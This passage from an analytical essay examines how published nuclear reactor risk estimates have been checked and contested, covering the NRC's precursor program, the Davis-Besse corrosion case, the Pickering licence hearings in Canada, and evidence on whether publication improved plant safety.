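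The program also covers events that are nobody's fault. When a diesel generator failed at Sequoyah in 2023, NRC inspectors first thought the owner was at fault. They later decided that no failing by the owner had caused the breakdown, and they never completed their risk evaluation. The ASP analysts did one anyway and found a ΔCDP of 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other. This is the right approach for people living nearby, because the danger to them from a failed generator doesn't depend on who was at fault.

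### Oak Ridge against the industry

The program's first results caused a long argument. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reported them in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, a study run by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where they worked as contractors from Science Applications. They reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail, and kept 169 as precursors. They estimated that 52 of these had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to severe core damage.

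They then added up the probabilities and divided by 432, the number of reactor-years in the study. The result was between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or one severe accident in every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated one core melt in every 20,000 reactor-years.

Three events contributed much of the total: the Three Mile Island accident, the Browns Ferry fire, and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where the reactor lost many of its instruments and cooled too fast. Three Mile Island counted as 1 because its core was actually damaged. Dividing 1 by 432 gives 2.3 × 10⁻³, so that accident alone made up about half of the upper estimate.

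William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre responsible for the study, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 or even 100. He also asked whether anyone could say, given the conditions of early 1979, that such an accident was due every 4 years or every 100.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities set up after Three Mile Island, assembled a team to check the Oak Ridge estimate. In September 1982 INPO concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. The table shows what each figure would imply for the 432 reactor-years in the study, during which one accident happened. INPO's row is the Oak Ridge range divided by 30.

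| Source of the estimate | Core damage accidents per reactor-year | Expected number in 432 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 1982 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Oak Ridge, revised in 1983 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ to 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| INPO, 1982 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Average of the plant PRAs published by early 1983 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.13 |

INPO's figure allowed for the expected benefit of repairs made since the Three Mile Island accident, as Minogue (1983) explains in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*. That makes sense in a forecast, but not in an estimate of how dangerous reactors had been. If the figure did describe the 1970s, the accident was very unlikely. INPO had also counted reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those extra years, which is hard to defend in either case. Minogue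 was the NRC's research director, and his office had paid for the Oak Ridge study.

INPO's other objections were about engineering. It thought that some of the events didn't belong on the list, that the event trees were too general to represent the equipment at real plants, and that Oak Ridge had given operators too little credit for coping with failures.

The last objection had the largest effect on the numbers. Oak Ridge had multiplied each failure by the chance that operators could not fix it in time: 0.1 if they could easily do so from the control room, 0.5 if they had to go to the equipment, and 1 if a quick repair was impossible. INPO changed some of the 1s to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01. If a safety system fails and its backup has a 1 in 100 chance of failing too, the event scores 10⁻² with a multiplier of 1 and 10⁻⁴ with a multiplier of 0.01. When the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards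 discussed the study in February 1983, Cottrell blamed these choices for the difference between the two groups' failure probabilities, according to the minutes (ACRS, 1983).

It is hard to tell from event reports which multiplier is right, because in most precursors nobody had to make the repair during an accident. The operators at Three Mile Island did have to, and they made the accident worse.

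### What the reviewers found

NRC staff told the same meeting that Oak Ridge had counted some risks twice, and that giving Three Mile Island a weight of 1 had biased the total. But the study had also missed some potential precursors. When the analysts reread a tenth of the reports, they found four more, and from this they estimated that they had originally caught 83% of the total.

The program exists to find near misses, but it underrated an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that had closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident, the worst in its data, without the core damage. Oak Ridge gave the event a low probability because the owner's report contained too little information about how the emergency water supply had been cut back.

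Science Applications was worried enough by the criticism to appoint its own reviewers. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues were independent of the study team but not of the company. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983), they said they thought the method was good at identifying and ranking important events, but they were much less happy with the industry-wide frequency, which they called a semi-quantitative indicator of past performance. Comparing it with the PRA of one plant had "no meaning of itself", because Oak Ridge had averaged over both main types of reactor and many different designs. They suggested sending all 529 shortlisted reports to the utilities, since an event harmless at one plant might be serious at another.

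By October 1983 Oak Ridge and Science Applications had lowered their estimate by only about a fifth. Minogue thought the revised figure and the PRA average were "not inconsistent" if one left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, assuming the repairs made afterwards had worked. This isn't very reassuring, because leaving these events out removes the best evidence that PRAs were missing something. By his own account, PRAs did not model the operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island well, and Rancho Seco arguably belonged to a class of accident that PRAs had not covered.

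The preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's final report on those years, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, also found a decline, though not all the decreases in failure rates were statistically significant.

The revision of the first estimate counts as "recalculated", but the most extensive criticism came from the industry, which had engineers and plant drawings that other outsiders lacked. The NRC later made such criticism easier for plant owners. Over 80% of the utilities that received a draft of the second report sent back useful comments. When the NRC went back to analyse the events of 1982 and 1983, it sent each owner the draft section about its plant and stressed that the owner was not obliged to review it.

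### Why adding up precursors is only a partial check

An analyst can, in principle, use the Oak Ridge sum to test a predicted CDF directly. This means adding the CCDPs and ΔCDPs of all the precursors in a period, dividing by the number of reactor-years, and comparing the result with the average CDF from the plants' PRAs. Several problems complicate this comparison, and they bias the result in different directions.

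The sum can count the same risk twice. Suppose that an invented plant suffers core damage only if three things happen together. It must lose power from the grid, which happens once in 25 years. Its diesel generator must be broken, which it is 5% of the time. And a last backup, which fails one time in 100, must fail as well. The true CDF is 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Over 1,000 years, a precursor program would typically record the following:

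| Precursors in 1,000 years (invented) | Calculation | Sum of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 40 losses of grid power | 40 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.020 |
| Generator faults lasting 50 years in all | 50 × (0.04 × 0.01 − 0.00002) | 0.019 |
| Total | | 0.039 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the true figure, because the two rows count the same accident twice. The first row covers the chance that the generator is broken when the power fails, and the second covers the chance that the power fails when the generator is broken.

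The reporting threshold has the opposite effect, because it excludes events that score below it. Faults that nobody notices or reports properly also have this effect.

The check also isn't independent of the prediction, because the NRC uses a PRA model to estimate how likely the rest of the accident was. In the pipe-break example, analysts whose model left out the shared electrical panel would publish a CCDP of 1 in 10,000 instead of about 11 in 10,000. Their prediction would contain the same mistake, so the two would agree even though both were wrong.

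Minogue made a related point in 1983. The start of an accident sequence is observed, but later steps in the event tree depend increasingly on extrapolation. Core damage is at the far end, so its frequency is the program's least reliable figure. He therefore ranked identifying important events as the program's best use, followed by looking for accidents that PRAs had missed, and put testing the total core damage frequency last.

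Comparisons near the start of the event tree are more trustworthy. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of their frequencies for initiating events and failure rates for safety functions were within a factor of ten of the Reactor Safety Study's. According to the 1983 minutes, the exceptions included the backup feedwater supply to the steam generators, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident a few years after the study. Even here the evidence was thin, because the failure rate for backup feedwater was based on eight events.

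A low score can also be misleading. In June 1980 a reactor at Browns Ferry failed to shut down. Oak Ridge estimated the chance of core damage at only about 3 × 10⁻⁴, mainly because the shutdown system had worked shortly before, so the fault could not have existed for long. Minogue still thought the event was of considerable importance for what it revealed about the system.

### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2004

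Davis-Besse was the hardest test of the NRC's use of risk estimates. In 2001, after cracks were found in the vertical tubes that pass through the top of another plant's reactor vessel, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why the reactors were safe without an inspection. Inspecting the tubes required shutting the reactor down, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel.

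By 21 November the NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant. According to NIRS, which quotes the draft, the staff applied Regulatory Guide 1.174's tests for licence changes. The staff's supporting memo was marked not for public disclosure, but the NRC later released it, with deletions, under the Freedom of Information Act.

The NRC never issued the order. On 28 November FirstEnergy gave the staff a range of estimates of how often a cracked tube might cause a small leak of reactor coolant, and how much this would raise the risk of core damage. The staff made their own estimate. The two sides then compromised, agreeing that FirstEnergy would shut the plant on 16 February, six weeks earlier than it had wanted (NIRS 2002). Until then, according to the NRC, FirstEnergy would run the reactor slightly cooler to slow the cracking, and would keep its backup safety systems available as much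 as possible.

On 7 March 2002, while the plant was shut down, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the top of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the coolant, and it was never meant to withstand the pressure. The lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

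Congress asked its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to investigate. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) was highly critical of the NRC. Inspectors had known about boric acid on the vessel and in the plant's air monitors, but had not realised what it could mean or fully passed the information on. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

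GAO also found that the decision to let the plant keep running lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so it used its guidance for licence changes, which it did not always follow. It took more than a year to give a rationale. GAO hired three engineering professors to examine the risk estimate. They found that the NRC's staff had not analysed the estimate's uncertainty, and thought it would have been large enough to make the estimate of questionable value. GAO concluded that the estimate was too low, but still above the level of risk the NRC generally accepts.

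The NRC (2004) replied that this last claim was "not factually correct". However, NIRS quotes a briefing from 30 November 2001 in which the staff acknowledged that the increase in risk could exceed the normal guidelines but argued that it would not be an undue risk to the public. GAO seems to have been right on this point, at least about what the staff believed when they made the decision.

The 2001 estimate covered leaks from cracked tubes. The vessel head had also been corroding for years, but no one had included that in a model or an event report, so the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program could not analyse the corrosion until someone found it.

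Few outsiders could have done what GAO did, because it had the NRC's internal emails, notes, briefing slides and calculations, and could interview the people who wrote them. Its report got the NRC to explain itself in public and in detail, but GAO was not using a published risk result, so this isn't an accountability gain in the sense used here. After the hole was discovered, the NRC changed its rules to require more thorough inspections of reactor vessels and gave its inspectors better training on corrosion. The hole and the agency's own review prompted most of these changes. The NRC disagreed with two of GAO's five recommendations, including the one for guidance on when to shut a plant down.

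### The record from 2015 to 2024

In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports. It screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection of a generator failure at Waterford that the owner had not reported as an event. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators or their ventilation, although two of those six came from one broken generator at Susquehanna, which was counted once for each reactor.

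Hunter counts 74 precursors over the decade, fewer than in any earlier ten-year period of the program. The only statistically significant trend was a decline at boiling water reactors. He reads this as a sign that the owners' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective, and he sees no indication that the relaxations granted on the basis of risk calculations are cumulatively increasing the danger.

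The low total is good news, but the lack of a trend is only weak evidence that precursors aren't becoming more common. The average is about seven a year, and chance alone will often move the yearly count by two or three, so a real but moderate increase could easily go unnoticed. Diesel generator failures may be an example. They accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the program's record set in 1990 to 1992, yet their ten-year trend is not statistically significant.

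The number of precursors also says little about the amount of risk. Two events, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the decade's total, and the other 72 share the rest. Both were "important" precursors, so each scored at least 10⁻⁴. If neither reached 10⁻³, all 74 together add up to somewhere between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻³. The country had roughly 950 reactor-years of operation in that time, which gives a rough frequency:

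- lowest: 0.0003 / 950 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year
- highest: 0.003 / 950 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

Siu and colleagues found a median CDF of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in recent PRAs, at least 15 times higher than the estimate from recorded events. This gap doesn't show that the PRAs are too pessimistic, because most of the risk they predict comes from rare events that score very high, and a typical decade has none. One significant precursor would have raised the total by roughly a third or more, and in the 1970s a single accident accounted for half the total.

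The NRC released the next edition, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), on 16 June 2026. A notice published the same day, Federal Register (2026), states that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 was serious enough for the agency's annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. The report to Congress covers significant precursors, so there were probably none that year.

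### Counts made outside the regulator

Academic researchers have tried to test PRAs without relying on the NRC's figures. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) starts with the number of core damage accidents worldwide, which was three to five in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on how one counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima. That is between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or four to ten times the recent American median.

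There were too few large accidents for much statistical analysis, so the researchers included smaller ones. They used a database of 99 nuclear events worldwide from 1952 to 2009, ranked by the cost of the damage, to compare how often damage exceeded a given amount with how often PRA simulations predicted it would. For events costing more than a billion dollars, the simulations underestimated the frequency by a factor of about 100.

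A factor of 100 is too large to dismiss, but it does not mean that a modern plant's estimated CDF is 100 times too low. The database goes back to the first years of nuclear power and covers many countries, designs and regulators, while a PRA describes particular plants at a particular time. The cost of an accident also depends on many things besides the reactor. The result is better evidence about the extreme end of the range, where specialists already suspected that PRAs underestimate risk.

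*The fair reward problem* (2019) is more favourable to precursor analysis. It describes nuclear power as better equipped than most industries to learn from near misses, because detailed plant models let analysts measure how close each one came to core damage. Its main criticism is that the measure ignores how severe the resulting accident would have been. Two precursors with a CCDP of 10⁻⁵ rank equally, even if one plant is in open country and the other is 25 miles from New York City.

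The NRC's models are still closed to outsiders who want to repeat its calculations. One way around this is to build a general model of a reactor type and adapt it to individual plants, as *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) does. Such a model will miss some of a plant's unusual features, such as a shared electrical panel. But its errors may differ from the NRC's, so an outsider would have something specific to ask about where the two models disagree.

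## Published plant risk summaries in Canada and other countries

The American plant examinations became outdated because owners had to submit them only once. Canadian operators have to keep recalculating their plants' risk, and they usually publish a new summary each time. The four newer reactors at Pickering, 32 km from downtown Toronto, have summaries from 2013, 2018 and 2022.

### What Canadian operators calculate and publish

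The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) sets out its rules for risk assessment in the CNSC's *REGDOC-2.4.2, Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) for Reactor Facilities, Version 2*. Once the CNSC makes the document part of a licence, the operator must:

- do a Level 1 and a Level 2 PSA, covering the reactor core and other radioactive sources such as the spent fuel pool;
- include accidents at full power and during shutdown, and hazards such as fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds;
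- allow for accidents that affect several reactors on one site;
- have CNSC staff accept the method and the computer codes;
- update the model every five years, or sooner if the plant changes a lot.

The duty to publish is weaker. The CNSC says only that operators "should" make a summary of the results and assumptions available to interested people, and it uses "should" for advice and "shall" for requirements. In practice operators do publish summaries, but the level of detail varies widely. Bruce Power's *Public Disclosure PSA Report 2024* (2025) covers two stations in 14 pages, while Ontario Power Generation's *Pickering Nuclear Generating Station A Probabilistic Safety Assessment Summary Report* spends 134 pages on the older half of a single station. Ontario Power Generation's latest report on its Darlington plant is dated December 2025.

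CNSC staff review the operators' computer models as well as their reports. The public sees neither the models nor the specific fault sequences, which the CNSC treats as security-sensitive. In 2024 Ontario Power Generation (OPG) also asked the CNSC to keep its hazard screening analysis for the newer Pickering reactors confidential. This is the study in which analysts decide which hazards they can leave out. Writing for the company in *Request for Confidentiality of Material Submitted in Relation to CMD 24-H5*, Bakardien argued that releasing the analysis could endanger staff and the public, and offered the published summary instead. That summary has a chapter on screening methods, so readers can learn the rules for leaving out a hazard but can't check how the analysts applied them.

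### The 2013 hearing and the missing total

In 2012 OPG applied to renew Pickering's licence. The station had eight reactors, six of them running. The company also wanted to operate the reactors beyond 210,000 hours at full power, the assumed design life of the pressure tubes that hold the fuel.

OPG had finished a new PSA for the four newer reactors, Pickering B, at the end of 2012. Its study of the older ones, Pickering A, dated from 2009. To let OPG concentrate on improvements after the Fukushima accident, CNSC staff had given it until the end of 2014 to replace the Pickering A study with one that covered external hazards.

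The CNSC's *Record of Proceedings, Including Reasons for Decision* (2013) lists 136 intervenors. Several objected to how OPG compared its results with its safety goals. OPG had a limit and a stricter target for core damage frequency (CDF), and another pair for large release frequency (LRF). LRF counts all large releases, whether or not they come early. OPG had to make improvements if a result was above the limit, and was expected to make them if practicable when a result was between the target and the limit.

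OPG compared each hazard with these goals separately. Suppose faults inside a plant cause large releases at 50% of the permitted frequency, fires at 40% and high winds at 30%. Each hazard is well under the limit, but their combined frequency exceeds it by 20%.

One group, CCNB Action, asked the commissioners to have the risk from high winds added to the other risks, so that they could see whether the plant met its LRF limit. It also wanted every core damage accident caused by wind to count as a large release, and OPG agreed to this for Pickering B. But the company refused to add the hazards together. It said analysts had used different methods and assumptions for each, some more pessimistic than others, and there was no accepted way to combine them. It acknowledged that a total "ought to be derived" eventually. The commissioners accepted this answer.

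Ontario Power Generation was right that a total risk figure is hard to interpret if it combines a best estimate for one hazard with a deliberately pessimistic estimate for another. That is a reason to publish the total with a warning. People near the plant are exposed to all the hazards at once, and if each hazard is compared separately with the full limit, an operator can meet the limit more easily by dividing the hazards into more categories.

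Greenpeace asked for a further step, a published estimate of the LRF for all six operating reactors by the end of 2013. OPG thought its existing licence conditions were sufficient. The commissioners renewed the licence, but ordered the company to provide three things before any reactor passed 210,000 hours:

- the revised PSA for Pickering A;
- updated PSAs for both halves of the station, including the post-Fukushima improvements;
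- a PSA for the whole site, or at least a method for doing one.

They also refused to let their staff approve the longer operation and kept that decision for a later proceeding with public participation. Greenpeace, the Canadian Environmental Law Association and three other groups had asked for another hearing once the missing results were public.

There is good evidence that outsiders influenced the whole-site order, because the commissioners issued it as part of their ruling on Greenpeace's request. It is less clear whether outsiders brought about the earlier deadline for the Pickering A study. The commissioners had themselves asked why the study wasn't ready, and their staff had suggested the new deadline.

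### The 2014 hearing

OPG submitted the revised Pickering A studies by 7 March 2014 but published summaries only about a week before the hearing on 7 May. It said a summary takes about two months to prepare once the technical work is finished. After intervenors complained, the commissioners gave everyone an extra week to comment in writing, and six intervenors did.

According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Record of Proceedings, Including Reasons for Decision* (2014), the risk from each hazard on its own was within Ontario Power Generation's limits. This time the commission's staff had also added the risks from the hazards together. The totals for Pickering B were within the limits, as was Pickering A's total core damage frequency, but Pickering A's total large release frequency was slightly above the limit.

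Greenpeace noticed that this last figure had fallen from 1.26 in an earlier estimate to 1.03 in a later staff paper, against a limit of 1.00. (These numbers are called "reduction factors" in the record, but they appear to be the summed LRF.) When the commissioners asked why, the staff said the later figure counted only accidents at power and gave credit for emergency equipment added after Fukushima.

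OPG reasonably argued for adjusting the sum. The original calculation assumed that the reactors ran at full power all year, then added the risk from shutdown periods, so it counted the risk for 120% of a year. The staff also argued that simple addition exaggerates the risk because some contributors are mutually exclusive. That is true of full-power and shutdown accidents if analysts calculate each for a whole year. But it isn't a reason to avoid adding the frequencies of different kinds of accident, because addition gives the exact total when the accidents can't happen together.

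The recalculation at Pickering, like the one at Watts Bar, brought an embarrassing figure down close to the goal, but at Pickering outsiders could read what had changed. The new figure was still 3% over the limit, which the staff blamed mainly on overly pessimistic assumptions about fires. They also denied that the plant had violated any limit, because in their view the limits applied to individual hazards and not to the total.

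The commissioners let the reactors run for up to 247,000 hours. Their staff did not expect to finish reviewing the new probabilistic safety assessments in detail until June 2015, about a year after that decision.

### Counting several reactors on one site

Greenpeace had also complained that applying the safety goals to each reactor separately created a "regulatory loophole", because a site with many reactors could expose its neighbours to more risk than a site with one. CNSC staff replied that they knew of no such loophole and that the goals were meant to make each reactor as safe as possible. This didn't answer the complaint, because six reactors that each just meet the limit can together produce more accidents than a single reactor.

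Multiplying one reactor's CDF by six would also be wrong, because an earthquake or a loss of grid power can affect all the reactors together and would be counted six times. In a preliminary calculation, the staff multiplied only the frequency of accidents that affect a single reactor, and found that this might lower the site's figure by about 60%.

That percentage also indicates how much of the risk comes from shared events. Suppose there are six identical reactors, each with a CDF of 1 in some convenient unit, and a share *m* of it comes from events that damage all six:

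- multiplying everything by six gives 6
- counting the shared events once gives 6 × (1 − *m*) + *m* = 6 − 5*m*
- a 60% reduction means 6 − 5*m* = 2.4, so *m* = 0.72

On these assumptions, nearly three quarters of each reactor's risk would come from events that damage all six reactors. The staff's lower figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a CDF for the site would count damage to all six as one accident, the same as damage to a single reactor, even though it could release far more radioactive material.

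OPG met the order by developing a method with the rest of the Canadian industry, and published it in March 2014. The method was only a concept, and nobody had yet chosen the numbers for its two numerical goals for a whole site. The company planned to settle the measures first, then try different ways of adding up the risks, and then test the method at Pickering, which it expected to take about three years.

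The plan did address one gap in the American safety goals, which was long-term contamination of the surrounding land. OPG described preventing it as the most important objective for a site. This comes close to the second grade of gain, "recalculated", but at the time of the hearing OPG had produced a method but no result.

### What OPG changed

OPG had made its largest safety improvements under the CNSC's action plan after Fukushima. They included pumps with their own power supply, which could add water to the reactors' cooling systems if the station lost all electricity. The CNSC staff reported how much these improvements had reduced the estimated risk:

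| Reactors | Reduction in CDF | Reduction in LRF |
|---|---|---|
| Pickering A | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Pickering B | 3.8 times | 9.3 times |

At the 2013 hearing, an OPG representative had estimated that the improvements could reduce Pickering's risk by a factor of ten. Only the LRF for Pickering B fell by close to that much, though OPG had not yet included all the improvements in its models. Greenpeace asked why Pickering A had benefited less, and OPG attributed this to differences in reactor design. This was a gain of the first grade, "explained", and Greenpeace could ask the question because before-and-after results were available.

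These improvements don't count as accountability gains, because the regulator had ordered them in response to an accident. NB Power (2021) says it made many changes to its New Brunswick plant as a result of its first PSA, completed in 2008. Those don't count either, because the operator found the weaknesses by doing the assessment, as in the American examinations.

Greenpeace may have had some influence on later work at Pickering. In 2013 the commissioners asked OPG for an action plan if its results exceeded the stricter targets. Greenpeace raised this request at the 2014 hearing. OPG answered that the commissioners had not used the word "direct", so it didn't need a plan in place before they allowed longer operation. It had submitted one anyway. The commissioners accepted OPG's reading but thought the plan needed more detail. They ordered a fuller version by August, covering physical improvements,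 operating procedures and the PSAs, and wanted a clear timetable for the work.

This is the closest the Pickering case comes to the third grade, "changed". But OPG was already planning some of the work, including new fire barriers, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

OPG also used its PSA to argue against adding filtered vents. CCNB Action wanted one on every reactor, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure in an accident. The commissioners told OPG to report on the idea. OPG concluded, partly from its PSA results, that existing and planned equipment was enough, and the commissioners agreed.

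### What Canadian critics still could not see

Greenpeace covered Darlington as well as Pickering. A report published by Greenpeace (2014) tabulated estimated frequencies for different kinds of fuel damage at Darlington, alongside an official Japanese subcommittee's views on how often severe accidents happen.

When OPG asked for a ten-year licence for Pickering in 2018, the group's *Intolerable Risk* (Stensil, 2018) asked the commissioners to obtain a list of every safety improvement the company had considered in its latest review, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. It also asked that the CNSC publish the cost-benefit analysis behind such decisions in future reviews.

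American critics could already read a similar comparison in the severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMA) analyses that owners filed for licence renewals. Although Canadians had more recent risk figures, Americans could see more of the owner's reasoning about what to fix. New York could therefore challenge a particular clean-up cost at Indian Point, while Greenpeace had to argue mostly about totals at Pickering.

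Intervenors' rights at hearings also matter. In the 2013 and 2014 records, the commissioners, rather than the intervenors themselves, put the intervenors' points to OPG and the CNSC staff. In the later *Submission from CELA, DNA and SHA*, Wilson wrote about testing the evidence of both OPG and the staff through cross-examination.

### Britain and Japan

In Britain, a public inquiry helped bring about the published limits on risk. Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector who heard objections to the proposed Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish the level of risk it considered tolerable. The Executive published this in 1988 and revised it in 1992. The upper limit for a member of the public was a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by a large industrial plant, and a risk of 1 in a million per year was broadly acceptable. Between those levels,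 an operator had to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

This is stricter than the American policy in one respect, because a British operator that meets the limit still has to justify not reducing the risk further. Companies that submit new reactor designs to the British regulators publish much of their safety case during the assessment, and anyone can comment.

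Since 2013, rules adopted in response to the Fukushima accident have required owners of operating reactors in Japan to reassess the reactors' safety after periodic inspections, report the results to the regulator and publish them. The best-documented outside use of Japanese risk estimates is a comparison with American plants by Narukawa and colleagues. It was published in 2026, so owners have had little time to respond. The researchers could see that the Japanese estimates had risen since 2004 only because owners had published results more than once.

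## Whether publication made plants safer

Outsiders sometimes got an operator to explain, recalculate or change something, but those cases don't show whether publication made plants in general safer. By most measures, American plants have become safer since their owners examined them in the early 1990s. But many other things changed in those years, and hardly anyone has tried to measure what publication contributed.

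### How far the estimates fell

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, reports in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) that the average core damage frequency of American plants has fallen tenfold since the early 1990s. It attributes most of the drop to programmes that use risk assessment to set priorities, better-performing equipment and changes at the plants. It adds that better models have given "a clearer picture of actual risk".

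In an earlier paper, John Gaertner of the Electric Power Research Institute and Doug True, a consultant, reported that the fall from 1992 to 2000 was nearly threefold. They showed each year's average only as a percentage of the 1992 level and did not name the plants in their examples, so readers could not check either. Markley (2001) forwarded the paper to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in a memo titled *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*. He noted that the paper did not seem to address requests to publish individual plants' results well.

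The size of the fall depends on which accidents the analysts count. Thaggard, the head of the NRC's risk analysis division, confirms a large drop in his presentation *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, but only for accidents that begin inside the plant. Earthquakes and other external hazards can add a lot to the total. A difference in which accidents were counted may partly explain why the figures from Siu and colleagues for the whole fleet only halved.

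A few high-risk plants can also dominate an average. One plant in Gaertner and True's paper stood below a lake, and a burst pipe could have flooded its safety equipment. The owner strengthened watertight doors, sealed openings in the walls, redesigned the drains and rewrote the emergency procedures. These changes cut the plant's total CDF by a factor of about 30. If such a plant started at 10⁻³, its repairs alone would lower the average for 100 plants by about 10⁻⁵, compared with an average of 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the early examinations.

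### Better plants, better data or friendlier models

A CDF can fall without anyone touching the plant. In the invented pipe-break example, the shared electrical panel brought the frequency of core damage to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Any of these three steps would reduce it:

| Step (invented) | New frequency | Is the plant safer? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gives each cooling system its own panel | About 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
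| Longer records show that the panel fails one time in 3,000, not one in 1,000 | About 4 × 10⁻⁷ | No, it was always this reliable |
| Analysts assume that operators restore the power in time nine times out of ten | About 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Only if the operators have a new procedure or better training |

Someone who sees only the totals can't tell these apart, and the third step produces a lower figure than the second without any new evidence.

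Estimates can also lag behind real improvements. At one plant Gaertner and True describe, the chance that a diesel generator would fail to start had fallen by a factor of twenty since the original examination. The figure in the plant's PRA had fallen only by a factor of five, because analysts blend new records with old ones. A plant's estimated CDF may therefore keep falling for years after its equipment has stopped improving.

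NEI tried to remove the effect of modelling by changing only the failure data. It ran the NRC's own models of six types of plant with data from before the risk-based programmes, then with current data. The CDF fell by a factor of 4.3 on average, ranging from 2.7 to 6.8. Fewer initiating events alone would have cut it by a factor of 3.0, and more reliable components alone by a factor of 2.1.

This is good evidence that much of the improvement is real. Component failure rates depend partly on what owners report. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, takes its records of emergency power failures from a database run by INPO, the utilities' own safety body. But an owner can't easily hide an unplanned reactor shutdown, and those fell from 285 in 1988 to fewer than 50 a year. If the factor of 4.3 holds for the whole fleet, the tenfold fall leaves a further factor of about 2.3 to explain. That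 part reflects new equipment and procedures as well as changes to the models, and NEI doesn't separate them.

The study is much weaker evidence about causes. NEI attributes the whole difference between the two runs to risk-based programmes, but it had no comparison group of plants without them. The difference therefore also includes the effect of anything else that made equipment more reliable over those 30 years.

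### Doing an assessment and publishing it

Blanco, Caro and Corbett's *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions* (2019) made a better comparison, between each reactor's events before and after its owner submitted the plant's examination, allowing for time trends. It used more than 25,000 monthly event records from 101 reactors between 1985 and 1998. Reactors had 8% to 27% fewer events per month afterwards. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?*, the average drop was 12%, and the 27% drop was at plants that had begun using PRA before the NRC asked.

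The researchers suggest that owners learned faster, because the same faults recurred less often. UCLA Anderson Review reports that they attribute most of the overall decline to this, but the percentages it gives don't support that. Recurring problems fell from 4.5% of events before the assessments to 1.8% after, which can explain only about a quarter of a 12% drop.

These results don't separate the effect of publication from the effects of the owner's own analysis and the regulator's review. Owners submitted their examinations just after finishing the analysis, and regulatory review and public access soon followed. The study estimates that an assessment costing less than $1 million cut production costs by $20.6 million, which gives owners a reason to assess their plants even if no outsider reads the results.

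No published study appears to separate the effect of publishing risk results from that of producing them. To separate the two, the NRC could have had every owner submit the same kind of assessment, then published a randomly chosen half immediately and held back the rest for some years. Researchers could then have compared repairs, equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns between the two groups. Comparing core damage frequencies (CDFs) would not work, because publication might change how owners calculate them.

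The best time for this experiment was 1988, when shutdowns were common. At that year's rate, researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a 30% difference after about one year, or a 10% difference after about ten years. At 50 shutdowns a year, they would need about six years to have the same chance of detecting the 30% difference, and about 60 years for the 10% difference.

The NRC's withdrawal of risk documents after 2001 is a poor test of whether publication made plants safer, because it affected every plant at once and left no comparison group. Thaggard found that safety improved less after 2000 than in the decade before. The loss of access could explain the slowdown, but owners had also made many of the cheapest repairs by then.

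### What else changed

Unplanned shutdowns had fallen to about 200 by 1991, before most owners finished their examinations, so something other than the published results must have started the decline.

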